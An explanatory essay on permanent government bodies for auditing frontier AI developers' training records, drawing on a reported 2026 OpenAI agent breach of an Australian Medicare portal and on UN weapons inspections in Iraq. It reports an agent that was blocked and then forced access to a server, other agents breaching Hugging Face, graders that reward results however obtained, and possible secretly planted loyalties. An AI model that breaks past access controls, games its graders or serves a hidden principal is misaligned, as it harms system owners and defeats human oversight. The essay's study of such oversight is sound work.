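# Standing government bodies for auditing how frontier AI developers train their models and comply with the rules

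## What a standing audit body would examine

A standing audit body for frontier AI would be a permanent government unit, with staff from several agencies, that investigates how a developer trained its most capable AI models and whether it obeyed the law and kept its own safety commitments. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Several laws and bills define them by the amount of computation used in training, often more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments of these companies rest on public information and publicly available products, and that developers who open their files usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

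MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that, since President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" in their documents for the technologies that federal law defines as artificial intelligence.

### How a frontier model comes about, and what records remain

A frontier model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting those numbers until the formula gives useful output. It starts with pretraining. Engineers gather text, computer code and images, much of it from the web, filter out what they do not want, and cut the rest into small units called tokens. The network then predicts the next token, trillions of times. After each batch of predictions, a program calculates how much each parameter contributed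 to the error and adjusts it slightly. One such run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. It leaves behind lists of data sources, the filtering code, configuration files, a curve of the prediction error over time, and checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals. It also leaves the data centre's scheduling logs, from which an auditor can tell which chips worked on which job and for how long.

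A pretrained network continues text but does not yet follow instructions reliably, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempt, and the training software makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. Many tasks involve tools such as a web browser or a command line, and some involve the live internet. The audit body would examine records of the tasks, the graders' code and instructions, the scores, and transcripts of the attempts. Small errors in the tasks or graders can have large effects. For example, if a grader checks only whether a figure is correct, a model that took it from a locked server earns the same reward as one that found it in a published table.

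Companies use models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Inside the company, a model writes code, runs experiments and takes tests. Access logs, permission settings, records of network traffic and security tickets document this period. If the company releases the model, it also has the results of safety tests, the memos in which managers approved the launch, the settings of the filters that block dangerous requests, a public report on the model and, later, incident reports. These stages overlap because companies test models during training and continue training them after release.

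The training history includes data, code, reward signals, checkpoints, computing use, decisions and incidents. Nothing in the training process forces a company to keep it. A single checkpoint of a large model can fill terabytes, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to delete most checkpoints. An auditor who arrives a year late may find records of the decisions but not the evidence behind them.

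### The Medicare portal, June 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened "during internal training and evaluation". The company's statement, relayed at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), describes the model as experimental, for internal use only, and without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The model was asked to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions, and OpenAI expected it to use published statistics.

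The agent first tried and failed to access non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare portal. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent chose to "scale the fence", in the words of Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and it read internal files and wrote its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, and ministers called the direct harm minor.

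Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The intrusion took place at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which led the company to review "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". After that review, its security team had the Australian intrusion on record by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia noticed the email on 11 September and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the matter nine days after the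 email was sent.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". That may be true, but nobody outside the company could check. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during those weeks. The formal notification came about a week later.

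OpenAI's account also changed. In its email of 10 September, the company wrote that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. In its statement of 28 September, it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have found this out through further work, or it may have used the word differently in the two texts. An auditor with the original logs could settle the point, but Australians without them had only the company's two accounts.

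### Four kinds of scrutiny

Officials could look into the June model in four ways, and each would start from a different question.

| Kind of scrutiny | A question about the OpenAI model | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | When a website refuses this model access, how often does it try to break in, and how often does it succeed? | A working copy of the model |
| Audit | Did OpenAI follow its own rules for running models without full safeguards, and does its account of June match its logs? | A standard to check against, and non-public records |
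| Inspection | What do the original logs contain, and which other runs that month had the same access to the internet? | A right to enter, look and question staff |
| Criminal investigation | Did a person or the company commit an offence that a prosecutor can prove? | Suspicion of a specific crime, and evidence that will stand up in court |

Evaluation is the most established of these in government. In the United States, CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. Brundage and colleagues define auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and assessing its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They have mainly private auditors in mind, but the definition fits a public body equally well. An auditor works within an agreed scope, while an inspector decides where to look and can pick a server, a room or a person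 that the company did not offer.

The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had opened no investigation into the Medicare incident because nobody had formally reported a crime, HeadTopics reports. According to the same article, the agent broke no current law, although Marles had said in September that the incident raised questions about whether it had. Without an investigation, no court will settle the question. The government has since accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One of them, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that took no reasonable steps to prevent harm done by its model. Evidence for such a charge would have to come largely from the training history, since any reasonable steps would have been taken before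 the harm occurred.

A standing audit body would mostly audit and inspect, using evaluation as one of its tools. It would refer suspected crimes to police and prosecutors.

### Why a test of the finished model is not enough

Evaluators with a copy of the June model could have measured how often it forces its way past a refusal, but they would not have learned why. The graders may have rewarded correct answers regardless of how the model got them. The training data may have included many worked examples of hacking, or a later round of training may have weakened the model's habit of stopping when a site denies it access. The cause determines the remedy and which other models are likely to have the same fault. For example, if the graders were the cause, the fault could extend to other models, because a company may use one set of graders for several.

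Nobody can yet recover such causes from the parameters alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, judges the techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for reliable verification by other parties, and adds that even developers find many properties of their models hard to verify. The scientists think several facts about a model's history can be verified today or in the near future: how much computing power the developer used, how it divided that power between purposes, where the training data came from, and whether the developer complied with safety-testing protocols.

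A model's training history can also help auditors find faults that testers would not think to look for. For example, someone might have trained the model to secretly serve a particular person or organisation, and this secret loyalty might appear only in circumstances that no test recreates. Auditors would have a better chance of finding it by looking for unexplained batches of data or training jobs without an owner.

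A standing audit body would also examine what goes wrong during development. OpenAI never intended to release the model that entered the Medicare portal, so a rule that required tests only before release would not have covered it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if no outside customer ever uses it, and they warn against treating an examination of a single component as an assessment of the whole company.

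Some safety commitments also depend on timing. If a developer promises to test a model for dangerous abilities before its staff start using it, an evaluator cannot tell from the finished model whether the test came first. An auditor can find out from dated records or from people who were there.

The records an audit body examined would come from the company under scrutiny, which may have kept them badly or left things out. Even complete records would not let anyone predict what a model will do next, because they would list every reward the model received but not what it learned from them. An audit body would therefore have to test models as well as read records. The volume of material would also be a problem. Even with full access to its own systems, OpenAI did not find the June intrusion until August, and it went looking only after a different breach.

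### Mandate, legal authority and access

How much of this an audit body could do depends on its mandate, legal authority and access. Its mandate determines what it may ask about, and its legal authority determines whether a company must answer. For frontier AI, it might have access to the model's parameters, the training process, the allocation of computing power, the minutes of meetings where decisions were made, and the staff.

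An audit body's mandate, authority and access vary independently, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Officials with a broad mandate but no authority can send requests, but a company may ignore them. Officials with authority but poor access may get truthful answers to all their questions and still never learn of a file they did not know to ask for.

The Australian inquiry was asked mainly to examine the government's own handling of AI-driven incidents, and also whether the law was adequate. It seems to have had little authority over OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of the recommendations, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would make little sense if a clear duty to report already existed. OpenAI offered a briefing and "supporting evidence" and later said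 that it was providing technical information, but the published documents give no sign that Australian officials could examine the training run itself on their own terms.

Ministers now propose a permanent regulator for AI safety. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, frontier developers would have to manage serious risks, maintain security controls throughout development, allow independent evaluation of their models and disclose incidents rapidly, or face significant penalties. This mandate would be broad and enforceable. However, the duty to allow evaluation would give officials access to the model, but not necessarily to the record of how the company trained it.

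### What "standing" and "multi-agency" add

Bot Mutiny reports that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the Australian review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The review drew on several agencies because Services Australia had the server that the agent entered, the Signals Directorate could help with the forensic work, and the AI Safety Institute could provide expertise on models. Bot Mutiny does not list the federal police, who said they had no formal report of a crime, and nobody made one.

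Joint work can create conflict because agencies want different things from the same facts. For example, an intelligence service may want to withhold what a regulator would like to publish. The Australian government released the review's recommendations but withheld the report, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that the reasons involved national security.

The review was temporary. The government commissioned it in September, about three months after the intrusion, and published its recommendations on 10 November. A standing body would already have existed when the intrusion happened in June, so developers would have known whom to notify, and its staff could have learned beforehand how OpenAI stores its logs. With enough legal authority, they could have ordered the company to preserve records before they were routinely deleted, and they could return a year later to check whether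 it had made the changes it promised.

A standing audit body faces difficulties that a one-off inquiry avoids. It has to recruit specialists whom the developers also want to hire, and keep them through years in which little happens. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised this about the government's plans in November, asking, "Where are those people in the plan?" Staff who deal with the same few companies every month may also come to share those companies' views, a risk familiar to financial and nuclear regulators.

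## United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

For a dozen years, United Nations inspectors tried to reconstruct the history of weapons programmes that Iraq wanted to hide. Much as an AI audit body would, they had to use an organisation's records, equipment and staff to establish what it had built and whether its own account left anything out. However, a frontier developer has little in common with Saddam Hussein's government, and no parliament is likely to give an audit body the powers that a defeated state had to accept.

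The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and with missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear material around the world, set up an Action Team for Iraq's nuclear programme. Kelley (2023), who was the team's deputy leader, gives an account of it in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. The team operated outside the agency's normal structure and reported only to the IAEA's director general and the UN Security Council.

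### The Security Council's demands

The mandate came out of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687*, adopted on 3 April 1991, gave Iraq fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its forbidden weapons and materials. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and any others they chose. Iraq had to surrender what they found, except for missiles, which it had to destroy while they watched. Sanctions on Iraqi exports would stay in force until the Council agreed that Iraq had done all of this. Thorne recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the agency had to send its first team almost immediately and had no budget for it.

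Kelley writes that Iraq's first nuclear declaration was only a few paragraphs long and covered only activities the IAEA already knew about. Within weeks, inspectors found undeclared facilities and tonnes of undeclared nuclear material. In August, *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)* condemned these violations and demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" and unrestricted access to sites, equipment and records.

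In October 1991 the UN Security Council approved plans for long-term monitoring in resolution 715. During the Council's debate, one speaker called the plan "a new type of occupation" by remote control and warned its supporters that they might be next. Iraq did not accept the resolution until November 1993.

### Inspection and monitoring in practice

According to Kelley, inspectors drove their own UN vehicles and did not have to say where they were going. Iraqi officials followed them and radioed ahead, so inspectors had little chance of surprising a site, and they had none when they went by helicopter, because those flights required a flight plan. An American U-2 aircraft in UN markings photographed sites from high altitude, and UNSCOM's office in New York chose the targets. Inspectors could question anyone they chose, but until 1995 the Iraqis refused to answer most technical questions fully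 and truthfully.

Inspectors destroyed some evidence in their early work. UNSCOM assumed the whole job might take 90 days, and the Action Team feared that inspections would end before it had put the equipment out of use. The team therefore broke up gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, before anyone had studied them properly, and lost the record of how Iraqi designs had developed. When inspectors later asked about such equipment, Iraqi officials sometimes replied that the Action Team had destroyed it and should know what it was. The IAEA also contaminated several environmental samples while handling them, and the false results led to wrongful accusations against Iraq.

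The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Status of the Implementation* (1994) describes how UNSCOM set up monitoring. Every six months, Iraq declared its dual-purpose equipment, meaning equipment with legitimate uses that could also help make weapons. Inspectors then made a baseline visit to each site, listed and tagged the equipment, and decided which sensors the site needed. At one chemical site they installed four air samplers and planned to add twenty more, along with cameras and flow meters. They expected to write monitoring protocols for about 30 missile sites, 50 chemical sites and 75 biological sites. A centre in Baghdad with a staff of about 80 would run the system, and visiting experts would rotate through it every three or six months. In its own later account, *The Ongoing Monitoring System*, Iraq complained that there was no technical reason to list many of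 these sites.

Tags and cameras could show inspectors what happened to equipment they already knew about. In *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (Amorim, 1999), a panel that reviewed the inspections for the Security Council noted that UNSCOM had not built its monitoring system to search for hidden weapons, because it had expected Iraq to disclose all its weapons beforehand. UNSCOM searched for hidden weapons separately. In October 1994 it reported that it was "approaching a full understanding" of Iraq's past programmes, but Iraq was still concealing an entire biological weapons programme.

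### The car park, September 1991

The sixth nuclear inspection, in September 1991, was the first in which a team searched for documents to map Iraq's nuclear programme. The IAEA's director general told the Security Council that the team had 45 members. Kelley writes that American intelligence supplied the addresses of two office buildings, that about 90 per cent of the people on the raids were American, and that many could read Arabic. The inspectors arrived before dawn and had to decide quickly which of thousands of pages to take.

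Iraqi staff had removed much of the material from the first building before the inspectors came. On 23 September Iraqi officials took back by force some of what the team had collected and never returned all of it. The next day the inspectors seized more documents at another building and refused to give them up. Iraqi guards held the inspectors in the car park for several days, until pressure from the Security Council made Iraq release them with the documents.

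The haul included two progress reports on the design of a nuclear weapon, which the team had quickly smuggled out of the country. Until then, inspectors mostly had to infer the purpose of buildings and machines from their appearance. The reports were the programme's own accounts of work on a weapon, and the Action Team used them for years to plan inspections. A declaration written for inspectors could not have served that purpose, because Iraq would have known who was going to read it. The audit body would have the same reason to want a developer's internal progress reports and messages as well as its answers to questions.

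The documents did not make Iraqi officials more forthcoming. When inspectors later questioned them about the progress reports, their answers were "vague and general", according to an inspection report that the United Nations published that year. The IAEA later noted that the seized papers did not cover the weapon designers' work from June 1990 to June 1991, a gap that nobody outside Iraq could see at the time. The designers had issued a 198-page report on that work on 10 September 1991, less than two weeks before the raids, but the IAEA obtained it only in 1995.

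### Growth media and the biological programme

Iraq maintained for four years that it had done only limited research on biological weapons, and some inspectors nearly believed it. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, describes a spring 1994 inspection report on Al Hakam, a plant in the desert. The inspectors concluded that the plant could not make biological weapons because it lacked the proper containment facilities. They also thought that UNSCOM now knew everything about Iraq's biological work. Al Hakam was in fact the programme's main production site. The inspectors had judged it by the safety standards of a careful weapons laboratory, which Iraq had not followed.

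UNSCOM made progress by asking Iraq's suppliers, whose records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories raise bacteria, most of it in 1988. Hospitals use growth media to diagnose infections, but Iraq's hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year and normally bought it in small packs, while this order had come in large drums. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes, leaving 17 tonnes missing. Iraqi officials said that the health ministry had ordered too much by mistake and sent the missing part to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it in 1991.

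This was good evidence because it came from companies that Iraq did not control, and the discrepancy was far too large for careless bookkeeping to explain. An AI auditor could similarly compare a developer's chip purchases with the training runs it declares. However, UNSCOM could not determine from import records which bacteria Iraq had grown or whether it had put them into weapons. In February 1995, according to the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995), the Iraqi leadership discussed how Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, might interpret the biological file.

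On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents, but it denied having filled any weapons. It repeated the denial in August in a document it called its "full, final and complete disclosure".

### Hussein Kamel and the farm

The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) contains UNSCOM's account of what followed. Iraq had threatened to end cooperation if the Council made no progress on lifting sanctions by 31 August. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. Six days later an Iraqi minister wrote to Ekéus, inviting Ekéus back to Baghdad and saying that Kamel had hidden information without his superiors' knowledge. On 17 August Iraqi officials told Ekéus that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

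On 20 August, as Ekéus was leaving, Iraqi officials directed him to a chicken farm that they said belonged to Kamel. The IAEA and UNSCOM found more than a hundred trunks and boxes of documents and other material there. The Independent reported that the papers looked surprisingly clean for a chicken farm. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* says that Kamel had "ostensibly" hidden them. Whoever put them there, Iraq had chosen what to hand over, so inspectors could not treat the collection as complete.

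The papers still helped UNSCOM (1995) check Iraq's statements and open new lines of inquiry. When its chemists confronted Iraqi officials with some of them, the officials admitted to a much larger programme for the nerve agent VX than they had declared that spring. The missile experts found that Iraq had destroyed 83 missiles in 1991, not the 89 it had reported. It had invented the other six to hide that it was making its own engines.

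Iraq admitted to the biological programme before inspectors had spoken to Kamel, though many people remember him as the man who exposed it. Ekéus met him on 22 August, five days after the officials had described the bombs and warheads. Iraq seems to have made its disclosures mainly because it feared what he would say. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), a record of the interview, Ekéus asked whether there had been missile warheads. Kamel said there had been very few, Ekéus suggested "25?" and Kamel said yes, which is weak confirmation because the question was leading.

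Kamel also said that Iraq had kept no missiles and that nothing remained of its biological weapons, but that it still had blueprints, production moulds and two launchers. He said that the launchers were with the Special Guards, in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme, and that officials had told weapons staff to take documents home. He told Ekéus that he thought there would be "a new war of searches".

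The accounts of these meetings differ on where the interpreter came from. According to UNSCOM's note, he came from the court of Jordan's king. Kelley says that UNSCOM brought a contract interpreter and that Kamel had him sent out, saying, "He works for me!" Kelley may be describing another meeting. He uses the story to argue that the UN had few ways of vetting its staff.

Until that summer, Iraq had said that it had destroyed the missing records or that they had never existed. It then handed over hundreds of thousands of pages on its nuclear programme alone, according to an IAEA report circulated by the United Nations (1995). Inspectors found it harder to believe Iraq the next time it said it had no documents.

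### Sensitive sites and palaces

After 1995 UNSCOM focused more on the organisations it suspected of moving and hiding material. Several of them, including the Special Guards whom Kamel had named, also protected the president. Iraq therefore had a real security reason to keep inspectors out, but it may also have wanted to hide material, and inspectors stopped at the gate of a compound could not tell which was the reason.

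In June 1996 Ekéus agreed to a compromise for sites that Iraq called sensitive. Inspectors would wait for senior Iraqi officials to arrive, and then normally only four would go in at first. The arrangement let UNSCOM into places that might otherwise have stayed closed, but the delay gave Iraqi staff time to burn papers or drive them off the site. Kelley concludes from his years in Iraq that inspectors who give up a right find it hard to get back.

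In late 1997 Iraq temporarily expelled the American inspectors and declared its presidential sites off limits. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and signed a memorandum in February 1998 that set special procedures for eight of these sites. Senior diplomats had to accompany the inspectors. The Security Council endorsed the memorandum in resolution 1154 and warned of the "severest consequences" for any violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, a collection of the resolutions. When the inspectors visited the sites that spring, the occupants had cleared out most of the buildings, so the inspectors could establish only what remained after months of public negotiation.

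The nuclear inspectors had fewer such confrontations. Iraq had created an office solely to deal with them and UNSCOM. Kelley writes that from 1995 to 1998 this office and the Action Team settled into a comfortable relationship in which each "owed its existence to the other". Small steps forward let both report progress and kept both employed. Iraq argued in *Iraq's fulfillment of UNSCR 687 (1991)* (1997) that only minor nuclear questions remained. Kelley's account is a first-hand example of how permanent inspectors risk growing close to the people they inspect, though the Action Team's conclusions about the nuclear programme turned out to be correct.

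Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections in August 1998 and with monitoring in October. It relented in November under threat of attack, but UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, reported in December that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Iraq did not let them return for nearly four years.

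### Borrowed staff and intelligence

Few people knew how to investigate a secret weapons programme, and most of them worked for governments. The Security Council had encouraged states to help "in cash and in kind", so many of UNSCOM's experts stayed on their home governments' payrolls. The IAEA had no centrifuge experts, so it borrowed them from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. From 1992, one of the two deputy leaders of its Action Team was always on loan from a US nuclear laboratory and the US intelligence community.

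Kelley describes a centre in Bahrain where intelligence officers from several Western countries briefed inspectors before they entered Iraq and debriefed them afterwards. The briefings were useful because British and American inspectors learned exactly what to look for, and the centrifuge experts arrived with the serial numbers of machines that European firms had sold to Iraq. The car-park raids would hardly have happened without the addresses the Americans supplied. But in October 1991, days after those raids, the UN conceded that inspectors had relayed Iraqi nuclear data to Washington, according to a Los Angeles Times report that Kelley cites.

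From 1996 UNSCOM also listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units to learn how they moved material ahead of inspections, using equipment and analysts from several governments. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used these operations to gather information for its own purposes. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. After the reports, diplomats who disliked Iraq's conduct also doubted UNSCOM's independence, and Russia, China and France were reluctant to send it back.

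Amorim's panel was meeting in those weeks. It accepted that inspectors would use intelligence, but recommended that the relationship with its providers be "one-way only", with states supplying information and getting none in return. It also wanted fewer staff on loan and more on the UN's payroll.

The panel reviewed eight years of work and found that inspectors had eliminated most of Iraq's forbidden programmes, though many discrepancies remained in the accounts.

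| Programme | What inspectors had established by 1999 | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No sign of weapons or of any practical means to make material for them | Some technical documents, the extent of foreign help, and how the programme ended |
| Missiles | The fate of 817 of 819 imported missiles | Seven Iraqi-made missiles, fuel, and 50 warheads of which inspectors found no remains |
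| Chemical | The destruction of over 88,000 munitions and 600 tonnes of agent | 550 shells of mustard agent, 500 aerial bombs, and the full history of VX |
| Biological | The destruction of Al Hakam and of 22 tonnes of growth media | The scope of the programme, since UNSCOM never accepted Iraq's declaration as complete |

### UNMOVIC

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC, under resolution 1284. Its staff were international civil servants, and the UN Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government. The UN recruited them from many countries and paid them from a share of the Iraqi oil revenue it controlled. The chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, reported to the Council every three months, and a board of commissioners advised him. UNMOVIC had to give the Council a plan for its structure, recruitment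 and training within 45 days of his appointment (UNMOVIC, 2000). Blix adopted the rule that UNMOVIC could receive intelligence from governments but not give them any.

These changes made UNMOVIC more independent, but Iraq would not admit it. UNMOVIC spent almost three years training inspectors, studying satellite photographs and working through UNSCOM's archive. Iraq agreed to let inspectors in in September 2002, as American forces gathered in the region. UNMOVIC was well designed and had wide powers on paper, but it had needed the threat of an invasion to enter the country.

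In resolution 1441 of November 2002, the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, offered it a final chance to comply, and gave it 30 days to make a new declaration. The resolution also strengthened the inspectors' powers. They could now enter the presidential sites on the same terms as any other site, which ended the 1998 procedures. They could also interview people in private, inside Iraq or abroad with their families, and stop all movement around a site while they searched it. However, few scientists agreed to speak without a witness, because the right to a private interview did not protect them after the inspectors left.

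Between November 2002 and March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. It found some empty chemical warheads but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. It also established that one of Iraq's new missiles could exceed the 150-kilometre limit, and Iraq began to destroy those missiles under supervision. On 7 March Blix told the Council that the remaining tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years.

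Kelley writes that the nuclear inspectors searched Iraqi trading companies without notice and seized a large quantity of data, which contradicted Western claims that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The inspectors found that Iraq had restarted nothing significant while they were away. Most of the tips they received from governments were suspicions they had settled ten years earlier.

### How governments read the gaps

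Most of the questions open in March 2003 had already been open in 1999. UNMOVIC based its list of unresolved issues on UNSCOM's last report and Amorim's, which it checked against the archive, new Iraqi declarations, suppliers' information, satellite images and intelligence. The American and British governments treated the missing items as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and invaded on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, the investigators who followed the troops, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991 and had no biological weapons left.

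The governments had some reason to be suspicious. Iraq had lied about its biological weapons, VX and missile engines, and it had produced trunks of documents after swearing that none existed. The 17 tonnes of growth media missing in 1995 really had pointed to a hidden programme.

Suppliers could prove that the growth media had arrived, and Iraq had no believable account of where it went. But most of the gaps in 2003 concerned bombs, shells and agents that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991, in quantities it could not prove. Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy its weapons in front of inspectors. It had blown up a great many in secret instead, and UNSCOM's 1995 report describes how this made quantities extremely difficult to verify. These gaps were poor evidence of whether Iraq still had weapons, because a government that had secretly destroyed everything would have had much the same gaps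 as one that had kept a few hundred shells. Searches that found nothing at the places intelligence agencies had named were better evidence, and they suggested that Iraq had no weapons.

The inspectors were more careful than the governments in drawing conclusions. In February 2003 Blix told the Council that Iraq could not account for 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he said, but he added that he could not exclude the possibility. Amorim's panel had similarly held in 1999 that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors look for things that are easy to hide, and that how much to accept is "a policy judgement".

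The Security Council's rules made the mistake easier by putting the burden of proof on Iraq. This was a sensible way to decide whether to lift sanctions, because only Iraq knew what it had done, but it meant that Iraq had failed to comply in 2003 whether or not it had any weapons. A rule that AI developers must keep training records would work the same way. A company that had deleted its checkpoints would have broken the rule, but auditors would still need other evidence to show that it had something to hide.

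## Multi-agency investigation units after a war

The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons programmes from 2003 to 2005, after the American-led invasion, is the closest precedent for a unit in which several agencies jointly reconstruct the history of a technical programme. Unlike the UN inspectors, who had to deal with an Iraqi government that was still in power, the group had Saddam Hussein in custody and millions of pages from his government's files. The CIA (2004) published the group's findings in three volumes known as the *Comprehensive Report*. Charles Duelfer, who led the investigation in its second year, had earlier been deputy head of UNSCOM. *Finding the Truth*, his article for a CIA journal, likens the job to a homicide investigation combined with a doctoral dissertation, because his staff had to understand events that were often years old.

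### From a search to an investigation

In September 2002 the Pentagon asked former UNSCOM inspectors how to look for Iraq's weapons. They recommended an investigation with help from Iraqis. War planners instead created a military unit, the 75th Expeditionary Task Force. It followed the invading troops and checked suspected weapons sites as they came under coalition control, but found no stocks of weapons.

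The task force wanted to remove a danger to soldiers, so it had little reason to preserve evidence about the past. Troops examined a site and moved on, and because the coalition had too few soldiers to guard it, looters often destroyed what was left. Soldiers ignored some documents and gathered others haphazardly. According to the CIA report, both Iraqi and coalition forces also burned papers. An engineer who wipes a misbehaving AI system to protect customers could similarly destroy evidence that a later audit needs.

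The armed forces and the CIA were sending separate teams to find the same Iraqi scientists. In May 2003, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Director of Central Intelligence George Tenet replaced these efforts with the Iraq Survey Group.

### The general and the adviser

Major General Keith Dayton built and commanded the group with money from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Tenet chose a civilian special adviser, who decided what it should investigate. Analysts came from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, Britain and Australia. About 1,600 people took part, including interpreters, guards and caterers, but according to the CIA report, the group had only 15 to 20 experts on Iraq's weapons at any time. The group worked at Baghdad airport, where one of Saddam's palaces became a secure office with direct links to American and British intelligence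 databases. It also had its own troops and two laboratories.

David Kay, the first adviser, had led the nuclear inspectors whom Iraqi guards held in the car park in 1991. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee in January 2004 that he had set two conditions for taking the job, which were that the group would work only on banned weapons and that he would have the independence and resources to run it as he thought best (*Efforts to Determine the Status of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004). Kay had also warned Tenet of "the moral hazard of self-investigation", since Tenet's agencies would in effect be checking their own pre-war estimates.

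By September 2003 Kay was fighting the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies over staff they wanted to use against Iraqi insurgents. He lost in November, when the group received other priorities alongside weapons. The generals had a serious case, since soldiers were dying and very few American intelligence officers spoke Arabic. Senator John Warner, the committee's chairman, told the hearing that Dayton and the regional commander disagreed with Kay. Kay was in this position because the group had been set up so that he chose its questions without controlling the interpreters and analysts he needed to answer them. An AI audit body that borrowed all its staff from other agencies could lose them in the same way, most likely during a crisis.

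Having the agencies investigate themselves seems to have done less harm. Kay said that nobody had pressed him to reach a particular conclusion, and Duelfer writes that Tenet's only instruction to him was to "find the truth". These accounts are credible because the result contradicted the agencies' main claims about Iraq. A subtler problem was that analysts kept testing the pre-war estimates one by one, even though they could now examine Iraq directly. Their leaders had to tell them forcefully that the estimates no longer mattered. Kay also thought that only an outside inquiry could establish why those estimates had been wrong and convince the public that it had done so.

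Kay concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles and left the country in December 2003. Duelfer, who succeeded him in January, changed the main question to why Saddam had built weapons at some times and given them up at others. He set up a team to study the regime's intentions.

### Thirty-six million pages

The group sent most of the captured documents to Qatar, where more than 900 people recorded, summarised and translated them. About 190 others in Baghdad picked out whatever looked urgent. Linguists wrote short summaries, which were stored in a database with scans of the originals, and an analyst interested in a summary could order a full translation. By September 2004 the database held about 36 million pages. Linguists had summarised roughly a third of them, which was everything that appeared directly relevant. The group had also just obtained another 20,000 boxes, about as much material as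 it had received until then.

This kind of triage depends on the person who writes the summary. A linguist who did not know the chemistry could miss an important line, and then no analyst would ask for the page. The collection was largely unsorted, and nobody could predict when something important would turn up. Some of the most interesting papers were forgeries, and Duelfer writes that their origin remained a mystery. OpenAI's review of its own agents last summer covered billions of runs, so an auditor of AI developers would need triage too, and would have to check the material it discarded.

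The group also examined signs that records had been destroyed. *Statement by David Kay on the Interim Progress Report* (Kay, 2003) describes the headquarters of Iraq's Revolutionary Command Council, where bombing had wrecked the upper floors but left the basement archive undamaged. On the shelves, investigators found small heaps of ash where someone had burned individual binders. Someone had also destroyed the hard drives of computers that a looter could have sold. At Abu Ghraib prison in July 2003, three months after Baghdad fell, a pile of burned documents was still warm.

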